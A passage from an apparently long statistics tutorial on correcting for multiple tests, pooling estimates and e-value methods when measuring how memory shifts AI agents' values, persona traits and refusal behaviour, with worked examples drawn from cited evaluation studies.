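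The models often failed this requirement. Across 16 configurations of models with reasoning on or off, the choice rate rose or stayed level through all seven versions in an average of 59.5% of cases, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. Reasoning raised the figure from 25.3% to 58.2% for the smallest GPT-5.4 model and also raised it for the two larger ones, but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% for GLM-4.5-Hybrid.

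Ajayi and colleagues used BH in a second, weaker test of whether a version's position on its ladder helps to predict choices at all. For each ladder, they fitted a statistical model to 80% of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. They then shuffled the position labels 200 times to estimate how accurate the predictions would be by chance. This gave one p-value per ladder, and they applied BH at 5% across the ladders of each model. Pooled over the 16 configurations, about 95.1% of ladders passed. A pass means only that position helps to predict choices. For the GLM-4.5 base model, 99% of ladders passed although only 10.1% of its curves never fell.

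In their main text, Ajayi and colleagues say they expect at most 5% false discoveries "on average" among the ladders they call significant. Their appendix states more explicitly that if they declare k ladders significant, "no more than ⌈0.05·k⌉ of those are expected to be false discoveries". This applies the guarantee to the k ladders declared in one study, whereas the theorem averages over repetitions in which k varies.

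The slip has little effect on their conclusion because so many ladders passed. If 95 of 100 ladders pass, the BH cut-off is 95 × 0.05/100 = 0.0475, which is close to the uncorrected 0.05. The correction matters much more in a study that declares drift in five of 60 dimensions.

The number of shuffles also limits which results can pass a correction. With 200 shuffles, the smallest p-value Ajayi and colleagues could obtain was 1/201, or about 0.005. No ladder could have met a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0005, and under BH none could pass unless at least ten did. This did no harm because about 95 passed. In the running example, however, a team that calculates a separate p-value for each dimension in this way needs at least 1,199 shuffles before any dimension can meet the Bonferroni threshold.

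### Dependent tests and Benjamini-Yekutieli

The original proof for BH requires the tests of unaffected dimensions to be independent, but scores for one agent's character rarely are. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended the proof to tests with a particular kind of positive dependence. Roughly, a larger p-value on an unaffected dimension must not make large p-values on the other dimensions less likely. Independent tests meet this condition, as do one-sided tests, which look for a shift in only one direction, if their random errors are normally distributed and positively correlated.

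Even where the proof applies, false positives on correlated dimensions still occur together. The MIT notes give the extreme example in which every test in the family is the same test and nothing has drifted. With 60 equal p-values, a team using BH at 5% would report no drift in 95% of studies and 60 false drifts in the other 5%. The false discovery rate is still 5%, but the expected number of false positives is 3, the same as with no correction. With independent tests, it would be at most about 0.1.

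The proof does not always cover tests of opposing values. Suppose the team tests whether memory makes agents more cautious and, separately, whether it makes them more daring. An agent that scores higher on one by chance will tend to score lower on the other. A small p-value in the first test therefore tends to come with a large one in the second, the reverse of what the proof requires.

The team might hope to avoid this by using two-sided tests, which count a shift in either direction. These tests ignore the sign of a shift, but they can violate the condition even when two dimensions are positively correlated. Suppose memory has no effect on patience but raises warmth by 2.5 standard errors, and the chance errors in the two have a correlation of 0.8. Three cases show the difficulty:

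- If the chance error in patience is zero, its p-value is large, and the test for warmth misses the 0.05 level about 18% of the time.
- If patience is three standard errors too high, its p-value is tiny. Warmth is probably too high as well, and its test almost always succeeds.
- If patience is three standard errors too low, its p-value is just as tiny. But the chance error in warmth now cancels most of the real drift, and the test almost always fails.

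The last two cases are equally likely, so when the p-value for patience, the unaffected dimension, is tiny, the p-value for warmth has about a 50% chance of exceeding 0.05. That chance is 18% when the p-value for patience is large. This proof therefore does not guarantee that BH controls its error rate in such a study, although BH may still do so.

The BY correction limits the false discovery rate to 5% under any form of dependence between the tests. It follows the same steps as BH but, for 60 tests, first divides the 5% by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/60, which is about 4.68. The MIT notes reproduce the proof, which also implies that the false discovery rate of ordinary BH at 5% is at most 4.68 × 5% = 23.4% for 60 tests, however they are related.

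In the running example, the team loses all of its findings under BY. The smallest p-value, 0.0002, is just above its threshold of 0.00018, and the other nine exceed theirs by more. Even at a level of 10%, the team would declare only two drifts.

Bonferroni also finds two drifts in this list at the 5% level. Like BY, it is valid under any dependence between the tests, and it controls a stricter error rate. With 60 tests, BY thresholds are higher than the Bonferroni threshold only from the fifth rank onwards, so BY can find more drifts than Bonferroni only if it declares at least five. A team that expects a handful of drifts and wants a correction that is valid under any dependence is usually better off with Holm.

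### Shuffling whole agent runs

Bonferroni, Holm and BY all allow for the worst possible dependence, even if the real dependence is harmless. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described an alternative in 1993 that estimates the effect of dependence from the data. For the running example, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the t-statistic for each of the 60 dimensions. This is the difference between the arms divided by its standard error.
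2. Randomly reassign the 128 agent runs to two groups of 64, keeping all 60 scores of each run together.
3. Recalculate the 60 t-statistics for these groups and record only the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 perhaps 10,000 times.
5. Declare drift wherever the original t-statistic is larger than 95% of the recorded maxima.

The shuffled groups are unrelated to memory, so the largest t-statistic from each shuffle shows how large the maximum across 60 dimensions can get by chance. If memory affects none of the dimensions, the largest t-statistic from the real groups will exceed 95% of those maxima in about 5% of studies, so the family-wise error rate is about 5%. A more powerful version removes the dimensions already declared significant and repeats the comparison with the rest, much as Holm improves on Bonferroni.

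The team has to shuffle whole runs. Shuffling separate answers would be pseudoreplication and would make the threshold far too low, while shuffling each dimension separately would destroy the correlations that the method is meant to use.

With 60 independent dimensions, the threshold for the t-statistic is about 3.4, the same as under Bonferroni. When dimensions are correlated, there are fewer separate chances for an extreme result, so the largest t-statistic tends to be smaller. In the extreme case of six blocks of ten, the threshold falls to about 2.7, and power to detect a shift of d = 0.5 rises from 28% to 56%.

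Negatively correlated dimensions help as much as positively correlated ones, because the method uses the absolute value of each statistic. A false rise in caution and the matching false fall in daring therefore count as one extreme value.

The benefit is smaller when correlations are moderate. If every pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would be about 3.25 and the power about 34%. The benefit depends on the scores of the individual runs, so a team can't calculate it from a list of p-values like the one above.

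Shuffling also assumes that if memory made no difference, a run's scores would be equally likely in either arm. Random assignment ensures this when memory has no effect of any kind. But if memory makes agents more varied without changing their average, the shuffled groups will not match the real arms exactly. Using equal arms of 64 runs reduces this problem. If the team matched runs in pairs, for example by giving both the same sequence of tasks, it should swap runs only within pairs.

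### A comparison on language model evaluations

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared eleven ways of handling multiple tests, not including BY, to choose defaults for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations had 3, 5, 10 or 20 conditions, such as models or prompts, and compared every pair on the same test items, making up to 190 comparisons. The number of items ranged from 15 to 1,000, and the scores were binary, continuous or on a five-point scale. Each setting was simulated 500 times.

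For each method, Arawjo measured the probability of at least one false positive. Power was the share of repetitions in which the truly best condition differed significantly from all the others. These are the averages for continuous scores:

| Method | At least one false positive | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Romano-Wolf | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.9% | 41.6% |
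| BH | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Romano-Wolf is a relative of Westfall-Young that draws new samples from the data instead of shuffling labels. Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary for correlated comparisons. The gap between Bonferroni's and Westfall-Young's error rates grew with the number of tests, and with 20 conditions the rates were 2.3% and 4.8% respectively. But Westfall-Young had only about two percentage points more power than Bonferroni, and Holm achieved half of that gain without resampling.

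BH had the most power because it limits a more lenient error rate, and Arawjo includes it only for reference. The BH results still help show how the method behaves when tests are dependent. The tests were two-sided, and the comparisons between conditions included opposed pairs. If condition B scores high by chance, for example, B − A is too large and C − B too small. Averaged over all settings, BH produced false positives in 2.5% of repetitions for binary scores, 3.5% for continuous scores and 3.2% for the five-point scale, all below the nominal 5%.

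The simulations offer some reassurance to teams that use BH on dimensions with mixed correlations, but they only checked false positives where no real differences existed. They don't cover the case of patience and warmth, which is difficult because one dimension has drifted and the other has not. A team could simulate that case with the correlations from its own pilot data.

Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for most evaluations with at least 30 items. For smaller ones, Arawjo recommends a method by Juliet Shaffer that improves on Holm by using logical links between comparisons, such as the fact that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. No such links exist between honesty, patience and a refusal category, so Shaffer's method would do no better than Holm in the running example.

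The main concern with Westfall-Young is that its error rate reached 6.9% for binary scores with 50 items. It was also slower, taking about half a second per analysis of continuous scores compared with 14 milliseconds for Romano-Wolf, but that hardly matters for a study that a team analyses once. Arawjo advises against Romano-Wolf when any group has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. Refusal categories in which agents almost always or almost never refuse are likely to meet that condition, so Holm is the safer choice for them.

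Biased judge models can also produce false positives. Arawjo simulated several kinds of judge bias and found that an ordinary t-test on the judge's scores gave a false positive in 15.3% of cases on average, instead of 5%. A bias that is equal in both arms cancels out, but if memory makes agents write longer answers and the judge model scores long answers higher, the memory arm will appear to improve on many dimensions at once.

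A stricter threshold protects poorly against the judge's bias, because the bias stays the same size while the standard error shrinks as the team adds runs. Arawjo instead has people score a random sample of the answers, estimates the judge's bias from its disagreements with them, and adjusts the test for that bias. In the same simulations, this reduced the t-test's false positive rate from 15.3% to 4.7%.

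## Choosing families of tests and pooling estimates

Bonferroni, Holm and BH all start from a list of tests, but the data don't determine what belongs on that list.

### How the family changes the result

Suppose the ten p-values below 0.05 in the running example come from three refusal categories (0.0002, 0.0040 and 0.0210), three persona traits (0.0007, 0.0036 and 0.0090) and four values (0.0019, 0.0140, 0.0330 and 0.0460). The Bonferroni threshold for each one depends on how many tests the team counts with it, and so does the power to detect a shift of d = 0.5:

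| Family | Tests | Bonferroni threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions in three models | 180 | 0.00028 | 19% |
| All dimensions in one model | 60 | 0.00083 | 28% |
| Values | 30 | 0.00167 | 36% |
| Refusal categories | 18 | 0.00278 | 42% |
| Persona traits | 12 | 0.00417 | 47% |

If the trait with a p-value of 0.0036 is modesty, it is significant after correction across the 12 persona traits but not across all 60 dimensions. A researcher who had already seen that p-value could reasonably argue that persona is a separate question from values and refusals, and readers could not tell whether the argument came before or after the result. But if the team tests each of the three groups at 5% and nothing has drifted, the study has about a 14% chance of at least one false positive.

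A developer who would rather report a stable agent can enlarge the family instead. Adding two more models lowers the threshold to 0.00028, so the persona trait with a p-value of 0.0007 no longer passes.

Under BH, splitting the list can add or remove significant results. The trait with a p-value of 0.0090 fails among all 60 dimensions but passes among the 12 persona traits, where it has the third-smallest p-value and its threshold is 0.0125. The value with a p-value of 0.0019 passes among all 60 but fails among the 30 values, because the strong results in the other two groups no longer raise its threshold.

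That kind of help from other groups can produce false positives. If all 18 refusal categories drift strongly and nothing else does, any drift the team declares among the 30 values is false. BH over the 60 dimensions sets a cut-off of at least 18 × 0.05/60 = 0.015, so with independent tests the chance of at least one false positive among the values is over a third. Testing the values separately would keep this chance at 5%.

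A workable rule is to group every test that could have led the team to the same claim into one family. If the claim is that memory changes an agent's character, a shift in any of the 60 dimensions would have supported it, so the family includes all 60. For a claim about persona, the family is only the 12 traits. A team that wants separate claims and one overall error rate can divide the 5% among the groups, equally or unequally. With 3% for refusals and 1% for each of the other groups, the threshold for a refusal category is 0.03/18, or 0.00167, twice what it would be if all 60 tests shared the 5% equally. The team has to make these choices before it sees the data.

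### One model or all 23

*ContextEcho* shows that the evidence a study needs depends on its claim. Ding and colleagues gave 23 models either the text of one real coding session or meaningless filler of the same length. At 12 points in the session, they asked five questions related to coding, such as which programming language the model liked best. The drift gap is the average assistant-style score after the filler minus the average after the real session. It ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, which had data from only one of the 12 points.

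Ding and colleagues report that 17 of the 23 models had an estimated gap of at least 0.30. This count does not test whether chance could have produced the large estimates, but each model's 95% interval can be used for that.

A reader who had one model in mind beforehand can rely on that model's interval alone. For example, someone who wanted to know about Haiku 4.5 can read its gap of 0.83 without a correction, because the other 22 models have no bearing on the question. A correction is needed if the reader picked Haiku because its gap is among the largest.

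The intervals also reflect variation within one session but not between sessions, because Ding and colleagues calculated them by resampling the 12 positions. The team later tested Sonnet 5 on 57 sessions and found an average gap of 0.165, with an interval from 0.129 to 0.201. But when it combined the scores of two judge models, the gap was 0.025 and the interval included zero, a problem that no correction for multiple testing would have exposed.

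Claims about the whole set need different evidence:

- *At least one model drifts.* If none did and the intervals were independent, the chance that at least one of 23 would exclude zero is 69%. A Bonferroni correction makes each interval about 1.6 times as wide.
- *These particular models drift.* A list of names needs a correction over all 23, with Holm if one wrong name would be serious and BH if a few would be tolerable.
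- *Every model drifts.* Each interval must exclude zero on the same side, and no correction is necessary because one failure defeats the claim. It fails here, since three of the gaps are negative.
- *Models drift on average.* This is a single test. The 23 gaps average 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.28, so the standard error is about 0.06 if the models count as independent. That is strong evidence for this session and these questions, which all the models shared.

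Ding and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.5 on two further sessions and got p-values of 0.017 and below 0.001. They write that no family-wise correction applies because they tested only one model there. That reason is not sufficient, because two sessions are two tests. A better reason is that they claim drift in both sessions, and a claim that requires both results to be significant needs no correction.

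The correction mattered in another experiment, which tested whether inserting a short reminder of the assistant's role made models follow strict formatting instructions more often. The pass rate rose by 8.1 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), but the Holm-corrected p-value was 0.073. The interval and the p-value come from different methods, so the correction may not fully explain why they disagree. The team had named this as its main comparison in advance, so it could have defended testing that comparison alone at the 5% level.

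### Testing groups before dimensions

A team can test in two stages instead of choosing between one large family and several small ones. It first tests each group for any drift, then tests the individual dimensions within the groups that show it. Daniel Yekutieli described a similar hierarchical version of BH in 2008.

The second stage needs an adjustment because the team has chosen groups that look promising. *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (Benjamini and Bogomolov, 2011) gives an example with 100 groups of two tests and no real effects. The researcher selects the groups with at least one p-value below 0.05, about ten in total, and applies Bonferroni at 5% within each. A selected group contains a false positive if either of its p-values is below 0.025, which is true of about 51% of the selected groups, compared with 5% of all 100 groups.

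Their solution is to multiply the level inside the selected groups by the share of groups selected. In the running example, the procedure could work like this:

1. Calculate one p-value per group by multiplying its smallest p-value by its number of tests. This gives 0.0002 × 18 = 0.0036 for refusals, 0.0007 × 12 = 0.0084 for persona and 0.0019 × 30 = 0.057 for values.
2. Apply Holm's method to these three p-values. Refusals and persona pass, and values fail.
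3. Two of three groups passed, so use a level of 2/3 × 5% = 3.3% inside each of them.
4. Apply BH at that level. Among the persona traits, 0.0007 and 0.0036 pass. Among the refusal categories, only 0.0002 passes.

Without the adjustment, the persona trait with p = 0.0090 and the refusal category with p = 0.0040 would also have passed. Applying BH to all 60 dimensions gives five drifts, compared with three here. The two extra drifts are that refusal category and the value with p = 0.0019, whose group failed the first stage.

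The first stage can use other group tests. A test based on the smallest p-value detects one large drift well but many small ones poorly. If all 12 persona traits had shifted by d = 0.2 in the same direction and their errors were independent, the average shift would be 3.9 standard errors from zero, even though most of the individual tests would miss the shift. If the errors instead had correlations of 0.5, the average would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero.

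Benjamini and Bogomolov's procedure guarantees that the share of false positives in each selected group, averaged over those groups, is at most 5% in expectation. The share among all declared drifts can be much higher. In one of their examples, 36 groups have one correct finding each, and four groups have ten findings each, half of them false. The average over the 40 groups is 5%, but 20 of the 76 findings, or 26%, are false.

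Their basic theorem also assumes that p-values in different groups are independent. In the running example, the same 128 agents supply the scores for all three groups, so the theorem doesn't cover the example. The team could check the error rate by simulation, or use Holm over all 60 dimensions and accept the loss of power.

### Pooling the estimates

All these methods leave the estimated drifts as they are and change only the threshold. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, propose changing the estimates. They fit one multilevel model in which the true effects share a distribution, and each noisy estimate moves towards the mean of that distribution. For a drift study with a normal distribution, the formula is:

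pooled estimate = μ + B × (d − μ), where B = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here d is the observed shift on one dimension and s is its standard error. The true shifts across all dimensions have mean μ and standard deviation τ. As the true shifts vary more relative to the noise, B rises from near 0 to near 1, and the estimate moves from near μ to near d.

A p-value of 0.0036 for modesty corresponds to an observed shift of about d = 0.52, with a standard error of 0.18. If μ is 0 and τ is 0.1, B is 0.24 and the pooled estimate is 0.13. Its 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.30, so the evidence for drift is no longer convincing. If τ were 0.3, the pooled estimate would be 0.39 and the interval would exclude zero.

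The model estimates τ from all 60 dimensions. If nothing had drifted, sampling error alone would give the observed shifts a standard deviation of about 0.18. If τ were 0.1, the standard deviation would be about 0.20. Sixty dimensions are barely enough to distinguish those two cases, so the team should fit the model so that its intervals account for the uncertainty about τ, as Gelman and colleagues recommend.

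They tested the approach in simulations based on coaching for a school test in eight schools. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and the standard errors were 9 to 18 points. Comparing every pair of schools with separate estimates produced at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With the multilevel model, the figures were 5% and 89%. But the multilevel model also found fewer differences. When the true effects varied twice as much, 12% of comparisons were significant with separate estimates and only 3% with the multilevel model.

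*ContextEcho* includes a case where pooling would have helped. In a check on the judge, DeepSeek V3 had a gap of −1.00, based on five answers per arm, while the other 18 models averaged 0.39. A multilevel model would have pulled this noisy estimate up towards that average. When Ding and colleagues repeated the measurement with 125 answers per arm, the gap was 0.44. Empty responses from the original provider had contributed to the first result.

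Pooling understates a large drift in one dimension when the rest are stable. If refusals of weapons requests weaken by d = 0.8 and the other 59 dimensions don't move, the standard deviation of the true shifts is only 0.10, and the model shrinks the estimate from 0.8 to about 0.21. Its interval would still exclude zero, but a reader would mistake a large drift for a small one. A test with a Bonferroni correction would easily detect this drift, at about 4.5 standard errors, and the correction would leave the estimate at 0.8.

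This happens because a shift of 0.8 is almost impossible under a normal distribution with a τ of 0.1. Gelman and colleagues didn't test such a case in their simulations, because they drew the true effects from a normal distribution, as the model assumes. Assuming a distribution with heavier tails would shrink an isolated large drift less.

The method also assumes the researchers have no prior reason to expect a larger effect on one dimension than on another. Gelman and colleagues say the model should include any such knowledge, and that outcomes from disparate areas take more work to model. A drift study could use separate means and spreads for values, persona traits and refusal categories. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a positive shift on each dimension, because an average over honesty, humour and refusals means little if the signs are arbitrary.

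A model can include random effects without pooling the comparisons being tested. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general statements, applied no correction for multiple testing because its models had random effects for participants and for the conclusions they judged. Those effects shrink the estimates for individual participants and conclusions, but not a difference between laypeople and language models if that difference is a fixed effect, meaning the model estimates it without a shared distribution. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) points out that pooling requires the parameters being compared to come from a common distribution themselves.

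Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, separates correcting for multiple tests from pooling estimates. The framework models each score as the sum of an overall mean, a fixed effect for the language model, random effects for the question and its subject, and noise. It first tests whether the language models differ at all, then compares pairs with a correction. The random effects remove variation in difficulty between questions, but they don't shrink the differences between language models.

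Mandujano Reyes applied the framework to six models that answered the same 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction, and three still did afterward. Under the mixed model, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033, so two defensible analyses gave different results for that pair. Comparing every pair of models in *ContextEcho* would require 253 tests.

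### Whether to correct at all

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that researchers should not adjust for multiple comparisons. Researchers who adjust treat chance as the default explanation for whatever they observe, and he thought this contradicts empirical science's premise that nature follows regular laws. Adjusting also causes them to miss real effects, and he thought it better to follow some false leads than to overlook an important finding.

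His first argument is weak for language models, because their answers vary by chance even when the prompt stays the same. His second argument depends on how much work it takes to follow up a lead. In a drift study, that often means only running more agents.

Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, takes a position between Rothman's and routine correction, arguing that the need for a correction depends on the claim. If a team will announce that memory changes an agent's character if any of 60 tests is significant, it has 60 chances to be wrong and must correct. If it bases a separate claim about modesty on the modesty test alone, the chance of wrongly declaring that modesty has drifted is 5%, however many other tests it runs. Rubin objects to researchers who correct for the first kind of claim but make only the second, because they lose power unnecessarily. *p-Hacking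 Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) applies the same reasoning even to tests that the researcher does not report.

Rubin is right about the 5%, but readers usually want to know what share of the announced drifts are false. Suppose five of the 60 dimensions shift by d = 0.5. Without a correction, the team should expect to detect four of them and declare about 2.75 false drifts among the other 55, so roughly 41% of its announced drifts would be false. Benjamini and Bogomolov are concerned with such errors among the results that researchers select.

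This share is high because real drift is uncommon and the threshold is lenient, not because of the number of tests. A study of 12 dimensions with one real drift would also have a false share of about 41%. A stricter threshold would lower the share in both studies.

Gelman and colleagues reject the starting point of both sides because they doubt that any effect is exactly zero. They worry more about estimates with the wrong sign or a greatly exaggerated size. This view suits drift studies, since memory probably alters most dimensions a little. But Gelman and colleagues accept that a classical correction "may not be such a bad idea" where effects are very close to zero. Their example is a claim that attractive parents have more daughters, which was one of about 20 comparisons that the data allowed. Drift in some refusal categories may also be very close to zero. Gelman later remarked in *In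 one of life's horrible ironies* that he now spends a lot of time worrying about multiple comparisons, and cited his work on analyses that researchers choose after seeing the data.

### When a missed drift costs more than a false alarm

Rothman's argument about missed findings carries more weight for a safety team. Suppose one of the 18 refusal categories has weakened by d = 0.5 and the others are stable. Without a correction, the team has an 80% chance of detecting the change and should expect 0.85 false positives. With Bonferroni over the 18 categories, these fall to 42% and 0.05. Skipping the correction adds 0.80 false positives and avoids 0.39 missed drifts per study, which is worthwhile if a missed drift is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

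That ratio assumes that every study contains a drift. If only one in ten does, a missed drift has to be about 22 times as bad as a false alarm. The calculation changes again if a second experiment is easy to run, because the team can then treat every uncorrected result as a reason to test that category on new agents. A false alarm then wastes only the extra runs, and the team can save the word "drift" for results that pass a correction.

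Under Rubin's distinction, a developer that holds back an agent whenever any refusal category appears to have weakened needs a correction, even if its safety team might not want one, because the decision depends on finding at least one significant weakening among 18 tests. Without a correction, and with independent two-sided tests at the 5% level, a stable agent would be held back about 37% of the time. The developer may accept that rate, but should know it. A question about one category, such as whether the agent still refuses to write malware, can keep the 5% level if the developer asks it regardless of the results in the other categories.

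Pooling is risky when the dangerous change is isolated, as with the weapons requests above. A safety report that uses a multilevel model should therefore print the original estimates next to the pooled ones.

A stricter threshold also makes it easier for a developer to find no significant drift. Such a result is not evidence of stability, especially when the power is 42%. To claim that no refusal category has weakened, the team has to set a margin in advance and show that any weakening in each category is smaller than that margin. These tests need no correction for multiple testing, because all 18 categories must pass. Ding and colleagues used such a margin to examine compaction, in which a coding tool replaces a long history with a summary. The average change in drift was −0.03, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.019, which is within their margin of ±0.08.

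The running example has too few runs for such a tight margin. With 64 runs per arm, a refusal category with an observed change of zero could still have weakened by up to about d = 0.29.

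## Testing behaviours that are found during the study

A study can reveal changes in an agent that nobody planned to test for. For example, a researcher reading transcripts from the memory arm may notice that agents have stopped pointing out mistakes in a user's code, which none of the 60 dimensions covers. If the team then tests whether memory caused the change, multiple-testing corrections for a fixed list of hypotheses don't apply directly, because nobody can count the hypotheses.

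### Why the same transcripts cannot test the idea

Suppose the behaviour occurs in 9 of the 64 agents in the memory arm and in 1 of the 64 in the reset arm. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would divide ten such agents at least this unevenly, gives a p-value of 0.017. But the researcher noticed the behaviour because it was unevenly divided. If the transcripts contain 200 behaviours that each occur in ten agents, and memory affects none of them, about 200 × 0.017 = 3.4 will divide at least this unevenly by chance. Someone reading the transcripts for differences between the arms will tend to notice these behaviours.

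Testing a behaviour on the same transcripts in which it was found is circular. A Bonferroni correction for 200 tests would work if the team knew it had implicitly run 200, but nobody reading the transcripts can list everything that would have seemed striking if they had come out differently.

### Splitting the agent runs

The simplest remedy is to split the runs in each arm randomly in half, into a discovery set and a test set, before anyone reads them. The team reads the discovery set, turns each candidate behaviour into an exact scoring rule, and applies the rules to the test set. Chance differences in the two sets are independent, so the test set's p-values have their ordinary meaning, and the team corrects only for the candidates it tests.

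The team has to split the data by run, not by answer. If it put 50 of each agent's 100 answers in the discovery set and the other 50 in the test set, both sets would contain the same agents with the same memories. At an intraclass correlation of 0.05, an agent's averages in the two sets would have a correlation of 0.72. Suppose memory has no effect, but the discovery set has a difference of 2.5 standard errors by chance. The test set would then have a significant difference about 41% of the time instead of 5%. Agents that inherited the same notes should go in the same set for the same reason.

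Splitting the runs leaves 32 per arm in the test set, which lowers the power to detect a shift of d = 0.5 from 80% to about 50% for a single candidate, and to about 26% with a Bonferroni correction over five. Testing all 60 dimensions on all 128 runs had 28% power, so splitting is no improvement for a behaviour the team could have listed at the start. If runs are cheap, the team can read all 128 transcripts and test its candidates on new agents.

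The separation also has to hold in practice, especially if a language model does the reading. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built a sandbox for systems that generate and test hypotheses automatically. The test data do not exist in the environment where the generated code runs, so the code could not read them even when it had the exact file path. Sargsyan is this strict because "no amount of FDR correction can rescue a biased p-value".

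### Evidence that can accumulate

When the evidence for a candidate behaviour is promising but inconclusive, researchers may consider running more agents and combining the results. E-values suit this kind of follow-up better than p-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, with larger values indicating stronger evidence. Its expected value is at most 1 when the null is true.

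An e-value can be thought of as the money a team has after betting $1 against the null hypothesis, at odds that give it no expected profit if the null is true. If the null is true, the team's chance of finishing with $20 or more is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise the expected amount would exceed $1.

A calibrator converts a p-value into an e-value. A common one is

E = k × p^(k − 1), with k between 0 and 1

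The team chooses k before it sees the data. When the null hypothesis is true and the test is exact, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of E over that range is exactly 1. According to *E-values* (2019), any non-negative decreasing function of p is a calibrator if its average over that range is at most 1.

With k = 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value of 2.2, a p-value of 0.001 gives 15.8, and any p-value above 0.25 gives less than 1. The conversion loses a lot of information. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that taking 1/E is essentially the only way to convert an e-value E back to a p-value. A p-value of 0.05 that is converted to an e-value and back would therefore become 0.45.

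In exchange, the team can multiply e-values from successive batches of data, and the product is also an e-value. According to *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024), if a calibrator has converted p-values into these e-values, each p-value must be valid whatever the earlier batches showed. The team can meet this condition by using new, independent agents in every batch.

### The e-BH rule

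Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the BH procedure to e-values. Their e-BH rule follows the same steps but ranks the hypotheses from the largest e-value to the smallest. For 60 hypotheses and a false discovery rate of 5%, the e-value at rank i has a threshold of 60/(0.05 × i), or 1,200/i. The team finds the smallest e-value that meets its threshold, then declares drift for that hypothesis and every hypothesis ranked above it.

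The rule controls the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on one another. If the team declares i drifts, each false one adds 1/i to the false share. Each declared drift has an e-value E of at least 1,200/i, so 1/i is at most E/1,200. The false share therefore can't exceed the sum of E/1,200 over all hypotheses whose null is true. There are at most 60 of these, and each has an e-value with an expected value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most 60/1,200 = 5%. This holds under any dependence because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. BH can exceed its target under some forms of dependence, as *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) points out.

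Wang and Ramdas's proof also holds if the team discards candidates for any reason, even after seeing their e-values, as long as the team still calculates the threshold using the original count of 60 hypotheses.

This freedom comes with a strict threshold. A lone discovery needs an e-value of 1,200, which with k = 0.5 takes a p-value of about 0.00000017, whereas Bonferroni requires 0.00083. The smallest p-value in the running example gives an e-value of only 35, and e-BH would yield no discoveries.

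Three independent batches with a p-value of 0.001 each would pass, because their e-values of about 15.8 multiply to about 3,950. With 64 agents per arm, each batch would need a shift of about d = 0.6 to reach that p-value, and the three would take 384 runs. If the team had planned all 384 runs and tested them together, shifts of that size in the same direction would give a p-value of about 0.000000012 and an e-value of about 4,560. Using batches therefore lets the team decide after each one whether the next is worth running, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

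Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that e-BH will typically be no more powerful than BH if the e-values are only converted p-values. The team can do better by constructing an e-value directly, for example as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under a specified shift divided by their probability under no shift. If the team specifies a rise of d = 0.5 and observes exactly that with 64 agents per arm, the likelihood ratio is about 55. Converting the one-sided p-value of 0.0023 gives an e-value of about 10. But the team has to specify the size and direction of the shift beforehand, which is hard for a behaviour it has only just noticed.

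### Language models that search for behaviours

A language model can also do the searching. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, measured how often such searches report patterns that do not exist. One language model, the discovery agent, questioned a target model and proposed general claims about it. One claim that held up was that an image model draws orange cats more often when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one.

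The study had two text tasks and three image tasks. It compared five search methods from earlier work, none of which used a statistical test. They ranged from asking the target model to describe itself to running an "investigator agent" that logged every answer and used the log to choose the next questions.

Madras and colleagues tested each claim by sending the target model 100 new queries and calculating a p-value. If a pattern doesn't exist, its p-value is equally likely to fall above or below 0.5, so doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 gives an estimate of how many claims are false. By this estimate, the methods had false discovery rates of about 0.4 to 0.95. One claim, based on a model's self-description, was that the model completed symmetrical patterns correctly much less than 90% of the time if they were dense or had dark backgrounds. When tested, the model succeeded on 99 of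 the 100 new attempts.

False discovery rates for a single task varied more widely. A method that searches for awkward cases had a rate of 0.83 on recipe lengths when Gemini 3.5 Flash did the searching and 0.08 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A team studying drift therefore can't assume that its own search has any particular error rate.

Madras and colleagues then combined each method with sample splitting and e-BH. The discovery agent used half of its queries to find candidates, and the other half provided new data for testing them. The target false discovery rate was 0.1. Each method's average rate fell to 0.02 or less on the text tasks and to between 0.07 and 0.19 on the image tasks. Madras and colleagues suggest that some rates stayed above the target because the discovery agent had worded hypotheses too loosely to test properly. The number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average.

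### How DISCO works

Part of that loss comes from having to fix the number of hypotheses in advance. In the recipe task, the budget was 900 queries in batches of 30, enough for at most 30 hypotheses. At a target of 10%, a single discovery then needs an e-value of 300, even if the search tests only 12 hypotheses, whereas it would need 120 if the formula used 12.

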